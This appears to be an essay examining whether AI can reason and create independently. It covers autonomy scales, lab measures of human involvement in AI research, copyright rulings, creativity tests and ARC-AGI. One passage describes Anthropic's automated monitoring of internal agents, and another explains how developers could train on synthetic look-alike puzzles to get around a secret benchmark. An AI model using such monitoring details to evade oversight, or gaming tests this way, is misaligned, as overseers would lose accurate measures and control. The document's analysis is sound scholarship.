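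A machine independent of human goals would decide for itself what to do. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that philosophers and engineers use "autonomy" differently. In philosophy it is the ability to choose the goal of one's actions, and the Greek root means giving oneself the law. For NASA it is the ability to function independently to achieve goals, which someone else may have set. Adewumi and colleagues adopt a scale from 1990 that covers both uses. At level 1 a system achieves the objectives it was given, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives.

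Requiring level 3 seems too strict as a test of reasoning or creation. Andrew Wiles proved a theorem that Fermat had stated, and people still credit Wiles with the proof. But some goals leave the machine more to work out than others. A machine told to "find a new antibiotic" has to decide where to look, while one told to "check whether this molecule kills this bacterium" only has to do the check.

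A machine that works without guidance during a task is autonomous in the usual sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a definition of this kind from robotics, the ability to operate "without a human operator for a protracted period of time". Guidance varies as much as goals do. In a simple count of interruptions, typing in a password counts the same as writing "try induction instead", even though the password adds nothing to the reasoning and the suggestion may be the decisive step.

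If independence rules out tools, the model has to work without a calculator, a search engine or a harness to keep its notes. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 would then show some dependence on people, since it had a harness each time. But people use tools too, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether a test of AGI should let the human competitors have them. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

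Taking tools away can make a machine depend more on people. Kristian Freed, who answered the Transpolitica survey, pointed out that a system with no ability to act has to wait for people to run experiments and share the results. It seems more useful to ask what a tool supplies. A calculator supplies arithmetic, while a search engine can bring back the human records that a strict tester had excluded, including a page that solves the problem.

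Checking and selection come after the machine has produced something. If people may do neither, the machine has to recognise its own successes. Selection seems the more serious form of dependence. A mathematician who picks the one good idea out of ten thousand attempts supplies as much information as the answers to 13 or 14 yes-or-no questions. Confirming a single proof that the machine submits adds confidence but no content, just as journal referees check papers without becoming their authors. The two can merge in practice, because a person who rejects nine proofs and accepts the tenth has selected it.

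### From the strictest reading to the loosest

On the strictest reading, an independent machine receives none of these six inputs. That excludes every trained model and every educated person. Adewumi and colleagues call autonomy a relative term because genes and surroundings shape people's goals and actions too. They also mention relational autonomy, a concept from feminist philosophy which holds that people can be autonomous within relationships and mutual dependence.

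The strict reading makes a poor condition for AGI, even if we compare machines with humanity as a whole. A defender could point out that nobody taught the first people who did mathematics, so humanity did reason and create without outside help. A group of machines that started with no human records and developed its own mathematics would come close to matching that, and it would be a fascinating experiment. But the machines would still have human designers, and if they took a thousand years to reach Euclid's results, we would hardly call them more intelligent than a machine that read Euclid and built on his work.

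On the loosest reading, a machine is independent of human input if it runs unattended once someone has started it. A thermostat qualifies, since it can keep a house at 20 °C all winter while the owners are away. Adewumi and colleagues list it as the standard example of the simplest kind of agent, one that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. Under this reading, a thermostat fails to be AGI only because it doesn't reason or create, so "independently" adds almost nothing to the definition.

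One way to exclude the thermostat is to distinguish automated systems, which do what their designers specified, from autonomous ones, which make decisions and learn from their environment. Adewumi and colleagues also report this distinction. It rightly excludes the thermostat, but it makes decision-making and learning part of the meaning of independence. A definition that requires machines to reason already covers much of that.

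Transpolitica's survey uses a reading between these extremes. Its AGI is autonomous in that, "after being started", it runs without depending on "any active human intermediation", such as people selecting answers. So the definition excludes human guidance and selection but allows training data, human design and tools. It also doesn't assume that an AGI will choose its own goals. Bronwyn Williams, another respondent, wanted to treat AGI with desire, drive or will as a separate case, which she thought was the true point of no return.

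This middle reading seems the most workable for a machine that reasons and creates. It holds the machine to roughly the same standard as a researcher, who may have been to university and may have been assigned a problem, but who has to solve it. However, a prompt can give away the idea of a proof without any human stepping in after the start, so the reading must also require that the goal and the tools don't already contain the main idea of the solution.

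### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long used scales that run from full human control to none. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who divided the automation of remotely operated undersea equipment into ten levels. Self-driving cars have a similar scale. For AI, Morris and colleagues grade the machine's role, and Feng and colleagues grade the user's.

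| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: the person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Consultant: the AI does a substantial part, but only when asked | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: the two are equal partners and agree on goals and tasks | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences |
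| 4 | Expert: the AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Approver: the user removes obstacles and signs off important actions |
| 5 | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous | Observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off |

Morris and colleagues also include a level 0, at which a person works without AI. The same number doesn't mean the same level of autonomy on both scales, and "consultant" refers to the AI on their scale but to the user on the other.

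Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user always asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. At level 1 the user finds the reports and data, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. At level 2 the user and agent agree on a plan, and the user might hand over the reading but still form the hypotheses. At level 3 the agent plans and does the work itself, but asks which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. At level 4 it chooses its own data and stops only when it needs something like a password or the user's approval of the report's format. At level 5 it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

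The agent's abilities are identical in all five versions, so the developers decided how autonomous it would be. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot of autonomy if its task is simple and well defined. They give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, doing large numbers of sums without supervision.

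Morris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of other machines. They argue that greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible, but designers and users still choose among them. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may want to drive for pleasure, to learn, to take a driving test, or because bad weather has blocked the sensors. Likewise, someone might build an AGI and not let it act alone. Both papers also justify the separation on practical grounds, since risk depends on how people deploy a system as well as on what it can do.

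Morris and colleagues tie the two together more closely, though. They expect full autonomy to require an AI at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, because the higher levels of autonomy only work well if the AI understands people and can tell when it needs help. The papers also disagree about what full autonomy is. A level 5 agent knows when to consult people on Morris and colleagues' scale, but gives the user no way to contribute on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent that worked alone for a month and then asked one sensible question could be fully autonomous on Morris's scale but not on Feng's.

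*Defining AI Agents* reports a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That can be true of agents for open-ended work, but a narrow program that never consults anyone might already count as fully autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale, so the judgement means little unless it specifies the task.

If autonomy is partly a design choice, we can't learn much about how much help a machine needs by watching it work alone. Feng and colleagues propose measuring this with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent without help. If the agent fails, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and the agent scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. It gets level 3, because it needed at least advice to pass.

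This is the most direct way yet of measuring independence from guidance, but it is still only a proposal. It could require a lot of testing, since an agent at level 1 may need five rounds, and the result would depend on how good the helper's advice was. The tester also chooses the tasks and the pass mark. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as working without a *user*, which may be another AI. An agent that takes constant instruction from a second agent therefore has low autonomy in their sense, even though no person is guiding it. This matters now that, according to Anthropic, agents can delegate hours of work to other agents.

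### How laboratories measure human involvement

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research people still do. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Help Net Security reported the announcement as *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, but the milestone includes a goal set by people and human direction.

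OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the range of 4 to 8 hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work. The figure alone doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it doesn't show how many of those tasks would have succeeded without the researcher's intervention, or distinguish decisive hints from routine approvals. Nearly half of the successes may have involved no intervention after the initial request, which would satisfy the middle reading if the request didn't give away the solution.

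The amount of work agents do is much weaker evidence of independence. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but people were still deciding what most of that work was for, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures involvement on a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and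 test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at level 5. By subtraction, around two-thirds was at level 3, under close direction. Moving from level 4 to level 5 is a bigger change than one level suggests, because humans would stop setting the goal, supervising the work and making the final decision to deploy, all at once.

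An agent can be "under supervision" without anyone reading most of what it does. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person. These figures describe security monitoring, and the researcher who assigned a task may follow it much more closely.

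Both companies measured themselves and have an interest in the results. OpenAI calls its methods preliminary. Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and has noted that its own models made the ratings. The two sets of figures can't be compared, since one counts interventions in successful tasks and the other sorts all work by level.

Outside checks can matter a great deal here. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used its models. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the survey's size, questions and framing made it weak evidence. That criticism doesn't apply to the index, which uses work records instead, but nobody outside the company has yet confirmed the index. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators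 who, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, will have access comparable to that of its employees.

### Who is the author?

Companies can choose which kinds of human input to count, but American copyright officials and judges had less freedom because they were asked to rule on a specific picture. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named a program he called the Creativity Machine as its author and stated that the machine had created the work autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it had no human author.

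Thaler sued, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at its provisions about authors, who can own property, sign documents, have heirs, and have lifespans that determine how long copyright lasts, none of which fits a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place.

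The court never tested whether the Creativity Machine had worked independently. The judges relied on Thaler's application, which named the machine as the sole author. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but they refused to consider this since he hadn't made the argument to the Copyright Office. They also said that people can still hold copyright in work they make with the help of AI.

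The Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current systems to make them its authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how to express them, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures. Writing more prompts until a good picture appears doesn't change this. But if someone uploads a drawing and it remains recognisable in the result, that person is the author of the part that remains. People can also claim copyright in how they arrange or alter what a machine has made. The report is the Office's analysis of existing law and does not bind the courts, and individual works are still judged case by case.

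The Office gives different weight to the six kinds of input. Neither building the system nor setting it a goal makes someone the author of its pictures. Guidance counts toward authorship only if it determines the expression in the finished work. A person can therefore contribute the idea for a picture, reject a hundred versions and choose the last, and still not be its author. But a test of machine independence would have good reason to count all of those contributions as human input.

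These rulings therefore can't settle whether a machine has reasoned or created. Copyright requires an author who can hold rights, so it would exclude a machine's work, however intelligent the machine, for the same reason it excludes a pattern left by the wind. Thaler's claim that his machine had worked autonomously counted against him, because anyone can own less of a work the more a machine has replaced its human author.

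## What would count as a machine creating something?

Thaler's copyright application stated that his machine had created a picture autonomously, but the courts never had to decide whether a machine can create anything. The classic argument that it can't dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) quotes this remark together with Alan Turing's 1950 reply, which changed the question to whether a machine can ever "take us by surprise".

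Machines often produce results that their programmers didn't specify. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat him. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, uses this example to answer people who say that a computer can only do what its program tells it to do. She agrees that a computer can only do what its program *enables* it to do, but points out that if programmers could spell out the results in advance, there would be no bugs. Lovelace argued that a machine can't originate anything because it only does what we order it to do. Her premise is still true of an LLM, because the computer running it carries out exactly the arithmetic in its program. But her conclusion doesn't follow, because an order can specify a procedure without specifying the result.

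Surprise alone isn't enough for creation. A program that prints random letters is unpredictable at every step. Surprise also depends on what the observer expected, so a pocket calculator can surprise anyone who guesses that 17 × 24 is more than 500. The quality of the moves Samuel's program found is better evidence against Lovelace than his surprise at them. He couldn't have ordered those good moves, since he was the weaker player, but a defender of Lovelace could say he was surprised only because he failed to foresee where his orders would lead.

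### New, surprising and valuable

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. A string of random letters does not meet this definition because it has no value. Nor does a correct multiplication, because it uses a standard method to reach an unsurprising result.

Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea can be new to its maker, even if many people have had it before, or new to history, meaning that nobody is known to have had it. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but Boden still gives the girl credit for it, unless an adult had been encouraging her to speak in images and had dropped one or more of the key ideas into the conversation.

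That exception applies to machines too, because a prompt can do what the adult did. Unlike the girl, an LLM has almost certainly been trained on *Macbeth*, so the same remark from an LLM would probably be recall. Nobody can check all of a model's training data, so it can be easier to show that an idea is new to history, by searching the literature and asking experts. If people had never had the idea before, it can't have been in the training data. Creativity doesn't require an idea to be new to history, but that may be the more practical standard for a machine.

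Boden also describes three ways of being creative:

- **Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploring** finds something new within an accepted style of thinking, whose rules allow far more than anyone has tried. Someone who writes a new limerick is exploring.
- **Transforming** changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

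The line between exploring and transforming isn't sharp, because even a trivial change of rules allows something that the old rules didn't. Boden points out that professional artists and scientists spend nearly all their time exploring, although transforming gets the most attention. A definition of AGI that accepted only transformations would therefore exclude most scientists for most of their careers. David Deutsch's requirement that AGI create explanations is narrow in a different way, since a limerick can be creative without explaining anything.

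Early programs managed some of this. A family of programs called BACON, begun in the 1970s, found Boyle's law and Kepler's third law in the kind of data the original scientists had used. The programs had not been given these laws, though people had known them for centuries. Boden classes this work as exploring, because the programmers had primed BACON to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. She suggests that the real breakthrough by Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics could describe nature at all. BACON's programmers had supplied that main idea along with the goal.

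In a stranger case, a University of Sussex team used a program to evolve electronic circuits. The program made random changes to real hardware, kept the best results and repeated. The team wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the program produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. Nobody had asked for a radio or built in the idea of one. Still, the people who investigated the circuit had to work out that it was a radio, because the program had no means of recognising what it had made.

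Recognition matters because value is part of the definition, and Boden argues that judging value takes a society as well as science. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that they could prevent a deadly fever by washing their hands. Human ideas need recognition too, so it seems fairer to ask whether a machine can tell its own good ideas from its bad ones while it works. A graphics program by Karl Sims produces strikingly varied images, twelve at a time, but it can't judge them, so a person picks the ones it should develop further.

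In 2009, Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. Computers could pair concepts endlessly, but choosing the interesting pairs required extensive knowledge of the world. One of the best programs of this kind, JAPE, used a network of over 30,000 linked entries to produce riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Her ranking now looks dated because LLMs have a vast store of associations. But they learned those associations from human writing, so the advance in machine creativity came with a large increase in human input.

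### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's objection into a test. They thought that the Turing test encouraged programmers to build tricks that fooled the judges but not the programmers themselves. Their alternative therefore depends on what the machine's designer knows. In Riedl's restatement, an artificial agent passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

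1. The agent produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output results from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the agent produced the output.

Requiring a repeatable process rules out lucky accidents. The condition that the designer cannot explain the output addresses Lovelace's objection, because a designer who could explain it could have ordered the machine to produce it.

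The Sussex radio shows how awkward these conditions are in practice. At first it amazed the team that built the system, so it seemed to satisfy the third condition. Then they traced the circuit's behaviour partly to a soldering iron left plugged in nearby and the order in which they had set some switches. After that it no longer satisfied the third condition, and its dependence on the soldering iron made the second doubtful too. But the circuit hadn't changed, and it would be odd if a machine's creation stopped being a creation because somebody had studied it.

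Riedl reports a more general objection that no machine can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build the agent can also explain its output, given enough time. He extends this to systems that learn, because the designer can work out what data the system would have needed to produce the output.

Today's neural networks seem to raise the opposite worry, that machines pass the test too easily. An LLM's makers usually can't tell why it produced one metaphor rather than another. Vice says the test requires something the agent was not engineered to produce, and nobody engineers an LLM to produce a particular sentence. By that standard, almost anything an LLM writes would pass, including clichés and arithmetic mistakes.

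The test is either impossible or trivial to pass, depending on what "explain" means. If a complete record of the mechanism counts as an explanation, an LLM's makers can explain everything it writes, because they have the billions of numbers in the model, the prompt and the random choices, and could in principle rerun the calculation. No program could pass under that reading, and neither could a person if we had an equally complete record of their brain. If an explanation has to help a person understand why the model gave one answer and not another, the makers usually don't have one, and nearly every output passes.

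Riedl's point about training data doesn't settle whether a model has created something. Finding a poem in the data would explain how a model came to recite it. But if the poem is new, a list of the texts that influenced it wouldn't explain how the model got from those texts to the poem, just as a list of the books Shakespeare read doesn't explain how he wrote *Macbeth*.

A defender of the test could choose a reading between the two and require an explanation that would have let the designer predict the main idea. That would exclude JAPE's riddles, since its designers knew the recipe for each type of joke. But an LLM's mistakes would still pass, because the test doesn't require the output to have value.

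In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Selmer Bringsjord said that a machine would get his attention if it could produce a novel "of the right sort". He would then check that nobody had stored the novel, or passages of it, in the machine beforehand, hoping he wouldn't recognize Proust. Quality and a check on where the material came from seem closer to what people mean by creation than the designer's ignorance of how the machine produced the work. Boden expects scientists to explain creativity in general eventually, and Shakespeare's image of sleep would be no less creative if someone explained how he thought of it.

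### Creation to order

Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test is based on whether a machine can meet a series of requests, rather than on whether its designer can explain what it produces. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and constraints that the result must satisfy. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a story and meets every constraint. The story doesn't have to be good, or better than an unskilled person could write. A human referee who knows the art form can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person.

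The constraints make the test hard to pass by copying. Many stories about alien abduction exist, but an evaluator who keeps adding details will soon reach a combination nobody has written. In 2014, Riedl judged that no story generator could pass, because most needed people to supply a description of the story's world first. Current chatbots can write the talking-cat story in seconds.

To compare agents, each evaluator sets a series of tests, with one constraint in the first test, two in the second and so on, and stops at the first failure. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula is

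score = Σ nᵢ / |H|

where nᵢ is the number of the test at which the agent first fails for evaluator i, and |H| is the number of evaluators. This counts the failed test as well. Suppose an agent faces three evaluators and first fails at four, six and three constraints:

| Evaluator | First failure | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **4.33** | **3.33** |

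The printed formula gives 13/3 (4.33), while the mean number passed is 10/3 (3.33). Subtracting 1 from each nᵢ corrects the formula. The error adds exactly 1 to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking of agents, but an agent that fails every request would score 1 instead of 0.

Other difficulties matter more. Constraints aren't equally hard, so evaluator B may have chosen easier ones, and Riedl leaves the measurement of difficulty to future work. If an agent never fails, the formula has no value for nᵢ, and the length of the series depends on the evaluator's patience. The test also has no pass mark for intelligence. Riedl accepts this because the test still allows comparisons and a sceptic can always make a harder request.

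The test measures creation to order, which is its main problem for a definition that requires a machine to create independently. A person chooses what the machine should make, lists what it must contain, and judges whether it succeeded. The referee adds a further human check. Even the most striking ideas in the example, the abduction and the talking cat, are the evaluator's. As the list of constraints grows, the machine has to keep more things consistent but has fewer ideas left to supply. A high score therefore shows skill in carrying out other people's ideas, including ideas that no one has combined before. That skill is a real part of creative work such as illustration and scriptwriting, but a machine could have it without ever having a worthwhile idea of its own.

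### People and models on the same test

Psychologists measure a narrower ability called divergent thinking, which means producing many varied ideas in answer to an open question. The usual test is the Alternative Uses Task, in which people list uses for an ordinary object. According to *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, a typical answer for a brick might be to build a house, while a more creative answer might be to use it as a paperweight. People usually score the answers by hand, so the results depend on the scorers' taste.

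The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores the list using embeddings, which represent each word as a long series of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "cat" and "dog" are close together, while "cat" and "treaty" are far apart. The score is based on the average distance between the words. People who score well also tend to do well on other creativity tests.

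Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with a range of models on this task, using 500 replies from each model. Google's GeminiPro was statistically level with the human average, and GPT-4 scored above it. In a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people. The study covers no later models. The comparison with the top half is also a little unfair to the models, because that group includes only people who scored well, some of whom may have been lucky, while each model's average includes its poor replies.

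The models reused words across lists far more often than people did, which the average scores don't show. "Microscope" was in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" was in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's, while people's most common word, "car", was in only 1.4% of theirs. Because the task scores each list separately, a model could repeat one excellent list and score highly every time.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues have evidence that GPT-4 wasn't relying on that. They raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. GPT-4 then repeated itself less, and its average score rose above 72% of the human scores. Every model also did better on this task than when asked just for a list of ten words, so the models were responding to the request for different words.

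It's less clear that distance between words amounts to creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the task mainly measures novelty. To test whether the task is valid for machines, the study compares models with two programs that aren't creative. One picks words at random from a dictionary, and the other has built-in knowledge of how to score well. If programs like these can do well, a model's high score isn't good evidence of creativity. In Boden's terms, the task rewards the raw material for combining ideas, but it doesn't test whether "microscope" and "elephant" together make a joke, a theory or anything else of value.

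Writing is closer to what most people mean by creating. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model called Vicuna write haikus and film synopses, and measured how widely the ideas in each text ranged. Human-written texts scored higher than those from both GPT models, but the human writers were probably more skilled than the general public. The models scored higher on synopses under a second measure, based on how hard a text is to compress. Both measures can give a low score to a good idea expressed in plain, closely related words.

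Other studies have reached quite different results. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, found that models beat the average person on divergent-thinking tasks in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model at the bottom of that range does better than about 69% of people, and one at the top does better than 99%. Part of the advantage depends on the number of ideas, and a model can keep listing them without getting bored. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the findings in this field as contradictory and suggests that differences in method are the likely cause. The safest conclusion is that models can match or beat an ordinary person at producing varied ideas on request, but the size of any gap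 depends too heavily on the test to mean much.

### How similar are the answers?

GPT-4's tendency toward microscopes may be part of a wider pattern. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, selected 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They reported 25 of the models in detail. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing embeddings of whole replies, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

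When a model answered the same request 50 times, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for the motto of a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same one word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

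Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers need a better comparison. Two replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. In their analysis, 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither group measured how similar 50 people's answers would be, and without that figure nobody can tell whether models are more repetitive than people. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its comparison with unrelated replies only gives a sense of the scale.

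The dispute is clearest over one request, for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of replies, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had another model label the comparison in each of the 750 replies. They found one dominant comparison, a river, in 80.5% of the replies, and many rarer ones, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. In a set of replies from 43 of the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

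The critics' correction therefore makes this example more repetitive. It is also an unusually favourable example, since time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and most of these replies aren't new. But the request didn't ask for a new metaphor, and a familiar one is a good answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied. The default answers are therefore a poor guide to what models can do, though they show what models produce when nobody asks for originality. That matters for a machine that is supposed to create independently, but an instruction to be original is very little help, since it supplies no ideas and teachers give it to students all the time.

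Repeating an answer also doesn't make it uncreative. An engineer who answered the same question 50 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, might give the same design every time. The first answer would still have been creative, and the repetition would matter only to someone who wanted 50 different designs. If different models produce similar work, that is more a problem for a culture that relies on them than a reason to doubt that one of them has created something.

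Averages are also a poor way to find the rare ideas that change a field. Kekulé spent most of his career working within the chemistry of his time, and a psychologist scoring a random sample of his thoughts about molecules would probably have missed the benzene ring. Averaging a model's one remarkable idea with 50 ordinary replies could hide it too. To find out whether a machine has had such an idea, someone has to examine each idea individually and check whether it works, whether anybody had it before, and how much of it was already in the prompt.

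## How can a test tell reasoning from recall?

Whether an idea already existed also matters when judging reasoning. A model that proves there is no largest prime may have worked the proof out or recalled it from a textbook, and the proof looks the same either way. Asking the model to explain its steps doesn't show which it did, because it may have recalled those too.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* that accuracy can't separate understanding from earlier exposure to similar problems, and that adding more problems doesn't help. If one model scores 90% and another 91%, the second got a few more questions right, but this doesn't show whether it can do any kind of thinking that the first can't.

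Reasoning and recall also overlap. A student who remembers a formula and applies it to a new case has still reasoned, because the steps support the conclusion. So a test of reasoning has to allow some recall, but it must specify what the machine has to work out and ensure that the machine couldn't have remembered that part.

### Why secret questions aren't enough

Keeping a test secret is the simplest way to prevent the simplest kind of contamination, a copy of the test in the training data. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, include both a public set and a private one. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the original version and about five minutes on one from the 2025 sequel.

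*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third version, describes how a developer can get around the secrecy of the test puzzles. The developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, every secret puzzle will be close to one the model has practised, even if none is a copy.

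ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that this happened to both early versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles are given to models as grids of numbers, and ARC assigns a colour to each number. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model had clearly been trained on ARC material. It is less clear how much that helped, since the colour assignments alone don't solve a puzzle.

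### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win. The prompt for a model contains the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", followed by instructions for submitting a move. The player has to experiment, form a theory of the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

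The designers tried to exclude anything a player could have learned elsewhere. The games have no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. To check that two games differed, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was half the length of two separate programs. If one existed, the games probably had too much in common. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, and they designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

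Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a machine needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took on the level, and a is the number the machine took. If the person took 10 actions and the machine took 20, the machine scores 25%, because the ratio is squared. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and the official test stops there because it allows only five times the human number. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a machine that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 +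 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, which makes the score a practical version of Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so a machine can compute for as long as it likes between them. It also argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. If so, a model with a low score may be reading the grids badly rather than reasoning badly. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game through the same interface after researchers at Duke University gave it a specially built harness.

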